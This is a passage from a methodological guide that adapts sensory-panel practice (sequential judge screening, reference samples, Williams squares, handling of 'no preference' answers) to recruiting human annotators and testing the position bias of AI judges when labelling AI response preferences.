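and an ability of 0.40 means tasting the difference only one time in ten. An ability of 0.65 means tasting it just under half the time. Bradley himself thought the limits generally too low for choosing judges.

A correct answer is about 1.6 times as likely (0.65/0.40) from a judge at the upper limit as from one at the lower limit. A wrong answer is about 0.58 times as likely (0.35/0.60). The laboratory multiplies these ratios together as the answers come in. It accepts the candidate when the product reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%) and rejects the candidate when it falls to 1/19.

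Taking logarithms turns this rule into two parallel lines on a graph of correct answers against tests. Their slope is

ln(0.60/0.35) / [ln(0.65/0.40) + ln(0.60/0.35)] = 0.539 / 1.025 = 0.53

and they cross the vertical axis at plus and minus ln(19) / 1.025, or 2.87. After m tests with c correct answers, the laboratory therefore

- accepts the candidate if c ≥ 0.53m + 2.87
- rejects the candidate if c ≤ 0.53m − 2.87
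- gives another test if c lies between the lines.

The table follows an invented candidate for the beer panel.

| Tests taken | Correct so far | Reject at or below | Accept at or above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | Continue |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 9 | Continue |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 11 | Continue |
| 16 | 11 | 5 | 12 | Continue |
| 17 | 12 | 6 | 12 | Accept |

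She qualifies on the seventeenth test, with 12 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. A judge at the upper limit is about 23 times as likely to get that result as a judge at the lower limit.

A candidate whose ability is exactly 0.40 or 0.65 needs about 21 tests on average, while one who is always right or always wrong needs about six. Candidates between the two limits take the longest, and Bradley's formula gives an average of about 33 tests at an ability of 0.53. Bradley also simulated two judges. The rule rejected the one with an ability of 0.33 and accepted the one with an ability of 0.60, which is a little below the 0.65 he wanted but well above the 0.40 he meant to exclude.

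A laboratory with plenty of candidates can tolerate a higher risk of turning away good ones, but Bradley's rule still selects judges who are good enough, not necessarily the best available. The rule also assumes that ability stays the same during the test, whereas Stone expects people to improve as they learn. A laboratory could combine the two approaches by giving everyone some practice trials before starting Bradley's count.

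### Agreeing on words and reference samples

Once a descriptive panel has chosen its words, it ties them to reference samples, items with agreed values that everyone can taste.

For *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces* (2020), Byarugaba, Nabubuya and Muyonga trained ten students and staff at Makerere University in Uganda to describe five sauces. All ten ate beans at least twice a week and had taken a taste recognition test and a triangle test. They tasted the sauces together and agreed on 14 terms and their definitions. On the 15-point scale for saltiness, a 0.2% salt solution counted as 2 and a 1.5% solution as 15. For lumpiness, a particular millet and soya porridge counted as 15.

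The panel trained in two-hour sessions twice a week for eight weeks. Anyone whose rating differed from the panel's average by more than 10% tasted the samples and references again and adjusted their rating, until the panel reached a consensus. The researchers then held trial evaluations and checked whether each judge could reproduce their own ratings.

Judges move towards the group during the adjustment step, so some agreement is inevitable. A judge shows skill more clearly by rating the same sauce similarly on different days, or by placing an unlabelled salt solution correctly on the scale, because a judge can't do either just by following colleagues in the discussion.

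Other panels learn in smaller steps. In *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, judges first matched unlabelled samples to the agreed words, then ranked four or five samples by strength, and finally scored samples on a scale with a reference sample at each end. They trained for an hour a week for four months.

Descriptive panels usually train for between 10 and 120 hours, depending on how complex the product is, according to *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products*. Long training may make up for a small panel. *Development of a Sensory Flavor Lexicon for Mushrooms* used only six judges, half the number Stone recommends, but each had 120 hours of training and more than 1,000 hours of testing experience.

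### Consumers, perfumers and evaluators

None of this applies to consumer panels, which companies select to represent the market and do not train. Stone mainly requires that members use the product and brand. Byarugaba and colleagues asked 120 people who ate beans at least once a week to rate how much they liked the same five sauces. They had no descriptive training for the test, but they came from the university's food technology department, so they may not have been typical bean eaters.

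Fragrance companies employ perfumers, who compose fragrances, and evaluators, who smell successive versions and advise which one best suits the client's brief. Both can look like ideal judges of either question. They may recognise ingredients in a shampoo that a customer would describe only as "fresh".

ISO distinguishes an expert, whose knowledge or experience makes their opinion worth having, from an expert sensory assessor, who has demonstrated sensitivity and can give consistent, repeatable assessments. A perfumer would therefore still have to pass the panel's tests, and the advice about involved employees would keep perfumers away from tests of their own work. An evaluator can make an informed prediction about what shampoo buyers will like, but the company has to check it by asking shampoo buyers, who need no special sense of smell.

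Like the evaluator, staff at an AI company may predict users' preferences well, but their own preferences don't measure what users like.

### A discrimination test for annotators

A developer could screen annotators for analytic work by showing them pairs of responses in which one has a planted flaw. To test for factual errors, it could take an answer that says to boil an egg for six minutes, change the time to sixteen in a copy, and ask which response is wrong for a soft yolk. The triangle test would work poorly for text because anyone can find the odd response among three by comparing them word for word, without knowing which version is correct.

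To create a pair in which one response breaks an instruction, the developer can use a method that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for making training data. In Lambert's example, the developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks again without the rule about the letter. Candidates see both poems with the full request and have to pick the one that follows it. The developer should check both poems first, because the first may break the rule and the second may happen to follow it.

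Bradley's rule works here with different limits, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. If the developer rejects candidates below 0.60 and accepts those above 0.85, with the same 5% risks, the slope becomes 0.74 and the intercepts become ±2.22. A candidate at either limit would need 14 to 18 pairs on average, a small effort compared with months of poor labels.

If the flawed response in each pair of a screening test is always the shorter one, a candidate can pass by choosing the longer. An error is easier to find when the two responses differ by a single word than when they are completely different, so the test should include both kinds of pair. Passing a test on cookery is little evidence that a candidate can judge answers about contract law. The answer key must also be correct, or the test will reject the candidates who know most.

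Remote candidates can also paste the questions into a chatbot, in which case the test would measure the chatbot's ability instead of theirs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's annotators for a preference dataset could use internet search to check facts but could not use language models. Supervising candidates during the test would enforce such a rule better than just telling them to follow it.

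Annotators who pass screening still need a shared vocabulary. Wang and colleagues published guidelines that define each point on a five-point scale for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Under these guidelines, for example, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while repeating the question and giving reasons is verbose. A food laboratory would add complete responses with agreed ratings, as the bean panel did with its salt solutions, and later check whether annotators could rate similar responses correctly.

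There is some evidence that clearer definitions help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, reports that three expert annotators at first agreed unanimously on the correctness of only 61% of responses. That rose to 75% after they were told to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. The new instructions settled what the annotators were looking for, though greater agreement does not prove greater accuracy.

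In some projects, judges practice on the job. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with a data supplier in which the first weeks are for calibration, and he expects the buyer to discard a larger share of those early batches.

### Choosing judges who agree with the researchers

A developer that hasn't planted flaws in its test items can compare candidates' answers with its own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses by overall quality, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them. The researchers also scored candidates' written responses to sensitive prompts out of seven, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers then made a subjective choice, using soft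 cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flags and rankings and a score of 6 for the writing.

Screening candidates by their agreement with the researchers' answers is reasonable for analytic questions, provided those answers are right. If a response says that Canberra is in New Zealand, a candidate who marks the claim as correct has made a mistake, which anyone can confirm with an atlas. The researchers' answers serve the same purpose as the reference sample in a tasting panel.

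There is no such check for liking. A candidate who prefers a warm, detailed answer where the researcher prefers a short one hasn't made a mistake. If the developer rejects such candidates, the remaining annotators will tend to share the researchers' taste. Their agreement may then look like proof that the labels are good, even though the screening helped produce it.

In *HPSv3*, a paper on image generation, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 20 professional artists choose between the images in 600 pairs. To join the project, annotators had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The task was partly analytic, since annotators considered whether the image fitted the prompt, and partly a matter of aesthetic taste.

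A cutoff like this can greatly change the makeup of a group. Suppose half the candidates share the artists' taste and match them on 85% of pairs, while the other half have different tastes and match them on 60%. The chance of matching on at least 16 out of 20 pairs is about 83% for the first half and 5% for the second. About 94% of the annotators who pass would then share the artists' taste.

Ma and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on a choice more often than those of an earlier dataset (76.5% against 59.9%), and treat this as a sign of quality. Some of the rise could have come from screening for skill or attention, from screening for taste, or from the wider range of image quality in the new dataset, which made some choices easier. It is not possible to distinguish these causes from the agreement rate alone.

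The evidence from OpenAI is more reassuring. The researchers hired more labelers through the same suppliers without the screening test, and they too strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's. The unscreened labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Screening therefore did not produce a group with unusually uniform preferences, but its failure to raise agreement casts some doubt on what it achieved. Its stated aim, though, was to find people who would notice sensitive content, which agreement on ordinary rankings does not measure.

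OpenAI also trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of its labelers and tested them on the preferences of the rest. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%, which shows that the models had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the test could not detect a taste shared by all the screened labelers, because both groups consisted of screened labelers.

Researchers are an imperfect standard for judging labelers because they often disagree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. On that task, the average researcher might have missed the 75% cutoff that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. Leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help in the 2020 project.

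*The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects more broadly that developers reach high agreement scores by removing annotators who diverge, and so silence minority views. The argument is strong for judgements such as whether a joke is offensive, but weak for whether a program runs. Developers can address it by basing the pass mark only on questions with a checkable answer. They can include questions of taste in the same test to learn the candidates' preferences, as long as nobody fails because of them.

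### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Published accounts from these years mention qualifications and work records more often than tests of skill. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for scientific prompts, software engineering experience for code and fluency for prompts in other languages. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, required an undergraduate degree, fluent English, at least 200 earlier submissions on the recruitment platform Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99%. *JudgmentBench* (2026) recruited 51 expert lawyers to judge legal work.

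Requirements such as a law degree or a high approval rate are easy to check and probably exclude many unsuitable people. A law degree is good evidence that someone can judge a contract clause, but weaker evidence that they will read two long answers carefully late in the evening. A high approval rate shows only that earlier clients accepted the work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers report on their annotators, does not count simply hiring experts and trusting their judgement as quality control.

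Some projects do test or train people. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier NVIDIA dataset used only annotators who had passed a training course and preliminary assignments. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 professional annotators and required pairs of them to reach 90% agreement. When they differed, they had to follow the guidelines rather than personal judgement. That rule is similar to what a descriptive panel uses, but it would be the wrong one for finding out which answers Chinese users enjoy.

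Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined public documents on six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found few details about how the companies select and train annotators. OpenAI gave none for GPT-4 and later models beyond what it had written about InstructGPT. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic in its 2022 work chose crowdworkers mainly for how much they produced and did not filter them by agreement.

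Suppliers can also influence annotators' judgments in ways the developer may not see. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one supplier, Scale AI, more often called a response clearly better, while those from another, Translated, more often called it only slightly better. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, but Translated's prompts may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality. A developer could test these explanations by sending the same pairs to both suppliers.

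## Ordering the samples: position and carry-over effects

Even a well-trained judge's answers depend partly on the order of the samples. Position bias is a tendency to choose a sample because of where or when it was presented, such as favouring whichever comes first. A carry-over effect is the influence of one sample on the judgement of the next, as when a judge finds a beer thin because the previous one was a stout.

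Training panelists does not fully remove position or carry-over effects, so laboratories also order the samples to keep these effects from biasing the results. AI developers can easily copy part of this method by using software to swap the order of two responses.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that, from left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. A developer therefore learns little by asking annotators whether order affects them, and has to look for the effect in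 their choices.

The direction of the bias varies between settings. Nakajima and colleagues cite one replication with mixed results and another, using athletic socks, that found the effect only when passers-by were short of time. In a Californian supermarket study, shoppers took 52% of items from the middle row when identical products filled three rows. Nakajima and colleagues themselves found a bias to the right in Japanese supermarkets and in a campus cafeteria, where diners took about 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin for every 66 from the left.

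Reach may explain some of this. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima, participants wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to pick items off a shelf with the other. Those using the right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and those using the left took 63% from the leftmost. Picking up chopsticks is not a judgement of quality, so we can infer little from these results about how people read. But the finding about time pressure should concern projects that pay annotators by the item.

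### Grape juice, almond drink and ramen

Tasters usually take samples one after another, so a sample's position is when it is tasted relative to the others. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, had people taste two to five wines in sequence and then pick the best. The first wine had a large advantage. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* reports an advantage for the last sample in a long sequence of whiskies tasted outside the laboratory.

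Carry-over can also shift a rating in either direction. A mediocre juice may seem worse after an excellent one, which sensory scientists call contrast, or it may seem better because some of the first juice's appeal carries over to it, which they call convergence.

In *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues (2018) measured both effects with 540 regular drinkers of grape juice. Each person rated the colour, taste and overall appeal of a good, a medium and a poor juice from 1 to 9, and 90 people tasted the juices in each of the six possible orders. Position had a significant effect only on taste, where the juice served last averaged 5.7 and the others 5.9 to 6.0.

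Carry-over was not significant in two of the three statistical models the researchers fitted. The third showed a contrast effect, but only for colour. One reason may be that the tasters had water and crackers, which can clear a flavour from the mouth but don't affect the memory of a colour. The researchers suggest another reason, that people judge colour first. In the model that estimated carry-over in points, the largest effect was 0.15, while the good juice scored almost 3.7 points higher than the poor one in overall liking. No serving order would have changed the winner here, but an effect of that size could matter to a company comparing two nearly identical recipes.

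Order mattered much more in a Korean experiment. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023) had 322 women rate almond drinks and 287 rate vegan ramen, either in a university laboratory or at home. Every set of almond drinks included the same drink, and every set of ramen included the same ramen, so the researchers could compare ratings of one product across positions.

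| Product | Best position in the laboratory | Range of average liking across positions in the laboratory | Effect of order at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond drink | Last | 5.8 to 7.3 | Not significant |
| Ramen | First | 5.4 to 7.3 | Not significant |

Spacing is the most likely reason the home and laboratory results differed. People at home tasted one sample a day, while people in the laboratory tasted the whole set in one session. The laboratory tasters had water between samples, and crackers too with the ramen, but these did not prevent the effect. However, home tasters also prepared the food themselves and received larger portions. With about 50 people in each group, a small effect at home could also have gone unnoticed.

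The scores for the two products also moved in opposite directions. The almond drink was clearly better liked than its rivals, so it may have gained by contrast when it followed them. The ramens were all liked about equally, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that people had tired of the strong flavour by the fifth bowl. A fixed correction, such as taking half a point off whatever came first, would have made the ramen results more accurate but the almond result less accurate.

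### Codes, warm-ups and rinsing

Laboratories first give the samples meaningless names. Torrico and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues labelled their cups with random three-digit numbers, because "A" can suggest a top grade and "1" a winner. Annotation screens often use "Response A" and "Response B", which at least hide the models' names. If the software swaps the responses and leaves the letters in place, each response appears under each letter equally often. This protects the results from a preference for the letter A or for the first position, although the developer cannot tell the two preferences apart.

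Some panels also start with a warm-up sample, whose rating the laboratory discards. Yoon and colleagues justify this with earlier research suggesting that people may use the first sample to get used to the scale. Annotators could likewise start each session with two or three practice pairs, which would take a few minutes. None of these studies tested whether warm-up pairs improve labels for AI text, so a developer should treat them as a precaution.

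Rinsing has no close equivalent in preference labeling. An annotator who has just read a superb explanation of inflation may be harder to please with the next one. Unrelated material or time between the two may help, but the one-day gap used in the Korean home test is too long for a project that needs 100,000 labels.

### A Williams square for four samples

Any remaining order effects have to fall equally on every sample. Suppose the brewery has four beers, A, B, C and D. The simplest plan is to rotate them: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Each beer then appears once in each position, but B comes straight after A in three of the four orders. If A is very bitter, B will seem sweet to three out of four judges.

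A Williams square, named after the statistician who introduced the design in 1949, solves both problems.

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every column contains all four letters, so each beer appears once in each position. The next table lists which judge tastes each beer directly after each of the others.

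| | Then A | Then B | Then C | Then D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | – | Judge 1 | Judge 4 | Judge 2 |
| After B | Judge 3 | – | Judge 2 | Judge 1 |
| After C | Judge 2 | Judge 4 | – | Judge 3 |
| After D | Judge 4 | Judge 3 | Judge 1 | – |

Each of the 12 possible pairings of one beer directly followed by another occurs exactly once. If the letters are arranged in a circle, with A following D, the first judge's order, ABDC, moves forward by one letter, then two, then three. Each of the other orders starts on a different letter and takes the same steps. Because the three steps are different, each beer is followed once by each of the other three.

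For an odd number of samples, a laboratory usually needs two squares. With three juices, it needs all six possible orders, which Torrico and colleagues used. *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) provides ready-made tables for 4 to 16 samples, with about 50 consumers in each design.

The square balances only the influence of the sample immediately before, not of the one before that. It also doesn't remove the bias in each judge's scores. The third judge still tastes A last and may score it lower as a result. Averaging across judges helps because B, C and D each come last once too.

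### Balanced or merely random

Stone advises against simply shuffling the samples separately for each judge, because one product may land in the same position several times while another never appears there. He argues that first-sample effects cannot be eliminated, so the laboratory has to spread them equally across the products.

In a small panel, shuffling the order separately for each judge can leave a sample that is never tasted first. If 12 judges each taste four beers this way, any given beer has a 3% chance of never coming first (0.75 to the power of 12), and the chance that this happens to at least one of the four is about one in eight. A balanced plan for the same 12 judges, made of three Williams squares, puts each beer first exactly three times.

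Stone's advice matters less for a large labelling project. If software randomly orders each of 10,000 pairs, the new model's response will usually come first in 49% to 51% of them, and the remaining imbalance is harmless. With only 20 pairs, random ordering will produce a split of 14 to 6 or worse about one time in nine. Developers can therefore randomise the main body of pairs but should balance any small set they plan to analyse separately. Software can also easily give every annotator an even split by shuffling a list with equal numbers of both orders.

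### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

One extra term brings order into the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first response chosen) = logistic(score of first − score of second + b)

The number b measures position bias on the same scale as the scores. It is positive for a judge who leans towards the first response, negative for one who leans towards the second, and zero for a judge with no bias. If b is 0.2 and the responses are equally good, the score difference is zero and

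P = 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) = 0.55

so the first response wins 55% of the time. How much harm this does depends on how the developer handles order. Suppose annotators with this bias compare 1,000 pairs of responses from an old model and a new one, and the two models are in fact equally good. The table gives the expected results.

| Order of the responses | Wins for the new model | What the developer would conclude |
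|---|---|---|
| New model always first | 550 of 1,000 | The new model is better |
| Random, not recorded | 500 of 1,000 | The models are equal; the bias is invisible |
| Random and recorded | 275 of 500 when first, 225 of 500 when second | The models are equal, and b is about 0.2 |

The fixed order is the worst choice because the position bias, b, always favours the same model, so no analysis can separate it from a real difference in quality. A result of 550 out of 1,000 would pass an ordinary significance test, and more labels would make the false result look more certain. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, such as its headings or cheerful openings.

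Randomising the order removes that error. If the developer also records the order, they can measure the bias from a response's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. A response's log-odds are its score advantage plus b when it comes first and its score advantage minus b when it comes second. Half the sum of these two log-odds is the advantage, and half their difference is b. If the new model wins 78.6% of pairs when its response comes first and 71.1% when it comes second, its log-odds are 1.30 and 0.90. Its advantage is then 1.10, the same as in the egg example, and b is again 0.20.

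When the order is random but not recorded, equally good models still come out equal, but real differences look smaller than they are. Let D be the fraction of the time a judge picks the first of two equally good responses, minus the fraction of the time the judge picks the second. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for responses of similar quality, the estimated score difference shrinks to about 1 − D² of its true size.

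With b at 0.2, D is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10, and 99% of the difference remains. If a judge picks the first response 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% remains. Randomising the order without recording it is therefore good enough when the bias is slight, but works poorly when it is strong. Liu and colleagues derived the result for AI judges, but the same algebra applies to a person who follows the formula.

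Liu and colleagues warn that if a developer relabels every winning response as "A", nobody can recover which response came first. The order is also lost if a label contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

### When opposite biases cancel out

A developer who checks only how often annotators choose the first response overall can miss serious position bias in individual annotators. Suppose one annotator picks the first of two equally good responses 80% of the time, and another picks the second 80% of the time. Both then compare pairs in which an unbiased judge would choose the better response three times in four, and the better response comes first in half the pairs.

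| | Annotator who favours the first | Annotator who favours the second | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response chosen when it comes first | 92% | 43% | 68% |
| Better response chosen when it comes second | 43% | 92% | 68% |
| First response chosen overall | 75% | 25% | 50% |

The labels identify the better response only 68% of the time instead of 75%, even though raters choose the first response exactly 50% of the time overall. The estimated score difference falls by about a third, from 1.10 to 0.74.

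The remedy is to calculate how often each annotator chooses the response shown first. If the order is random, that share should be close to half whatever the quality of the responses, so the check needs no repeated pairs or answer key. Distinguishing a 55% share from chance takes about 400 labels from one annotator, but a few dozen are usually enough to detect an 80% share.

### Position bias in people who compare AI text

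The best direct evidence on annotators suggests that position has little effect on their choices. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Workers employed by the data company Karya read two responses on a smartphone, chose the better one or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Each model's responses appeared first and second equally often. The researchers also repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped. On average, more than 90% of the judgments stayed the same, and neither position had a noticeable advantage overall.

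Two features of the study may have reduced the effect of position. Three workers judged each pair and the researchers used the majority vote, which can hide one person's bias. The models also ranged from GPT-4o, which usually came out on top, to small models that performed poorly in these languages, so many pairs were probably easy to judge. Position has the most influence when the options differ little, as with the stockings. Choosing between two versions of the same chatbot is closer to that situation than choosing between fluent Tamil and incoherent text.

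An even split between first and second responses is not evidence against position bias if the responses were shuffled after people voted. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combines three collections of human preferences and reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. However, the researchers randomly assigned the labels "A" and "B" when they prepared the data, after people had voted. This would have produced a share of about 50% even if every voter had always clicked on the left.

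A real difference in quality can also be mistaken for a position effect. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 2,205 pairs in seven languages from a small team of experienced annotators. Leaving out ties, the annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. They may have favoured the first response, or stronger models may have supplied response A more often. Only comparing the same pairs in both orders can settle which it was.

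People who label AI text therefore seem to have little position bias when the responses clearly differ. It is still uncertain how much they have when the responses are close. Unlike a taster, an annotator can reread the first response, which should reduce the bias. It may not remove it, though, because people in the stockings study showed position bias even though they could look back at the first pair.

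### Position bias in AI judges

AI judges are easier to test because a developer can run every pair in both orders. Several groups did so in 2026, and the results varied widely from model to model.

Wedgwood and colleagues removed prompts that have one correct answer, then asked three AI judges to compare 27,734 pairs of responses. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61.2% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first response was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Reasoning models and the most capable models were generally closest to 50%.

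The twelve judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues leaned the other way on average, toward the first response. In 15.0% of decisions the judge chose the first response in both orders, and in 4.2% it chose the second both times. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. The averages hide the kind of cancellation described above. Qwen3-32B had almost no net lean, at −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet it kept only 68.1% of its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 had an equally small lean and kept 87.4%.

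The direction of the bias can even change for a single model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests and in Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where the first response won the majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, found that the same model leaned moderately towards the second. On the same summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second response. A published figure for a judge therefore cannot replace a test on the developer's own prompts and instructions.

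AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same pair for no visible reason, so swapping the order does not isolate position bias perfectly. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of advertising in chatbot answers, reports that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best judge did so 24.4% of the time. Some of those changes might have happened without the swap. When Yagubyan put the same questions to two OpenAI models 50 times, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's usual one, although the order also varied between repeats. To separate the two causes, a developer also has to repeat some pairs in the same order.

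*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because judges are inconsistent mostly on pairs that are close in quality, and those pairs often matter least for ranking models. This is a fair defence of using AI judges to rank models that are far apart in quality. It applies less well when a developer is comparing two successive versions of one model, because nearly every pair is close.

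Position bias can also change a ranking. Liu and colleagues reanalysed AI judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions. In the analysis without a position term, an early Claude model ranked above GPT-4. Adding a separate position term for each judge put GPT-4 first, as it was in human votes on the same responses. In another dataset, one judge, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs, chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs.

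The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This stops the bias from favouring either model, and doubling the number of runs is tolerable when the judge is software. However, averaging does not restore the lost signal. After averaging, the estimated sensitivity of one judge, Llama-4-Scout, was still only 54% of the value that Liu and colleagues obtained with a position term. A developer who weights judges by sensitivity would give that one too little weight. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but the test is easy enough to repeat for each new judge.

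### Swapping responses and shuffling pairs

Labelling involves both the order of responses within a pair and the order of pairs within a session. The order within a pair needs stricter control because it can directly favour one response. A developer should randomise it, make sure each annotator sees the two orders equally often, and store with each label which response came first and who judged the pair. This requires a few lines of code and two extra columns in the data.

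The order of the pairs matters less. If an excellent answer raises an annotator's standards, the annotator will apply them to both responses in the next pair and should still prefer the better one.

Carry-over can still do harm when it affects only one of the two responses. An annotator who has just read five answers that open with the same compliment may mark down a sixth, although a user who saw that opening once would not mind it. Comparing A with B and then A with C on the same prompt is also risky, because the annotator has already formed an opinion of A. Shuffling the pairs spreads these effects out, but annotators then have to read a new prompt each time. For prompts that include a long document, a developer may reasonably keep the pairs together.

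Fully balancing the main dataset, as a Williams square does, is impractical because 1,000 pairs would require 1,000 annotators to each judge every pair, for a total of a million labels. Balancing the sequence for a single judge also takes many servings. Nonyane and Theobald, in *DesignSequence Page for Sensory Studies*, provide sequences in which every sample follows every other sample, and itself, exactly once. A sequence for n samples has n² + 1 servings, so six samples need 37 and twenty need 401. Each judgement took about five minutes in Watts and colleagues' study, and at that rate even 37 servings would take more than three hours.

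If there are only four control pairs and the number of annotators is a multiple of four, the developer can use the Williams square above, with each letter standing for a pair. Half the annotators given each sequence would see the responses in one order and half in the other, which takes at least eight people. The developer could show the same pairs again in a later session with the responses swapped, to see whose verdicts change. The gap between sessions should be long, because an annotator may remember a striking response for weeks, whereas a taster given the same sample under a new three-digit code can recognize it only by taste.

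## Offering "no preference" and testing with identical pairs

Swapping the order of two responses keeps position from favouring either one, but it doesn't show whether the annotator had a preference. A form with only two buttons produces a winner for every pair, including pairs the annotator found equally good. Food companies can offer a "no preference" answer. They can also serve people two samples of the same product to see how many still name a favourite.

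### What the form lets people answer

A preference question can force a choice, offer "no preference" as a third answer, or ask how strong the preference is. The technical standards organisation ASTM International accepts the first two. Under its *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), people in a forced-choice test who have no preference pick a sample at random and can say so in the comments. If the form offers "no preference", the company has to decide how to count those answers. Companies typically split them between the two products, but ASTM also told them to report the percentage of "no preference" answers and consider it before acting on the result.

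The method does not directly measure how strong a preference is. ASTM also advised against asking more questions about the same samples, because a person's first answer may bias later ones, but it allowed open comments after the preference question. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025), still covers both forms and does not directly measure strength.

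According to Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2018), ASTM's 1998 guide for advertising claims had interviewers ask which product people preferred and accept "no preference" from those who said they had none. The 2016 guide called for a ballot that listed "no preference" as an answer.

A preference test needs more people if tasters with no preference are forced to choose. Suppose a quarter of drinkers have no preference between two beers, and the rest favour the new one by 60 to 40. If everyone has to choose, the quarter without a preference pick at random, and the new beer's share falls to 57.5%. According to ASTM's tables, 158 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60% share when the company is testing only whether the new product wins. Detecting a 57.5% share takes about 280. With a "no preference" option, the company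 could recruit about 211 people, set aside the quarter without a preference and still have 158 left.

This assumes that people without a clear preference really choose at random. If they lean slightly towards one sample, forcing a choice reveals it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar case with an AI judge. Of 7,000 pairs, 59.8% tied when the judge scored each response separately on a coarse scale, but only 3.9% tied when it compared the two directly. On pairs where the separate scores tied but one response was better by the researchers' reference measure, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate. Since each of those pairs had a better response, the result is weak evidence of what a judge does when neither response is better.

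### Two helpings of the same potato chips

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. When the samples were potato chips and the answer sheet had a single "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it, and the rest named a favourite. Printing the option first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference.

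Offering two or three ways to express no preference had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose one of them to as much as 60%. The chips were no more alike than before, so the share of people who report a preference depends heavily on the options the form offers.

The researchers also had people rate how much they liked each sample, and counted equal ratings as no preference. More people showed no preference this way, although Jeon and colleagues see logical objections to deriving preferences from liking scores. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), liking scales also produced fewer false preferences for chips, orange juice and cookies, but the effect tended to be slight. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to it having fewer categories. People are more likely to give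 equal ratings on a short scale whether or not the samples differ, so a short scale may hide real preferences as well as false ones.

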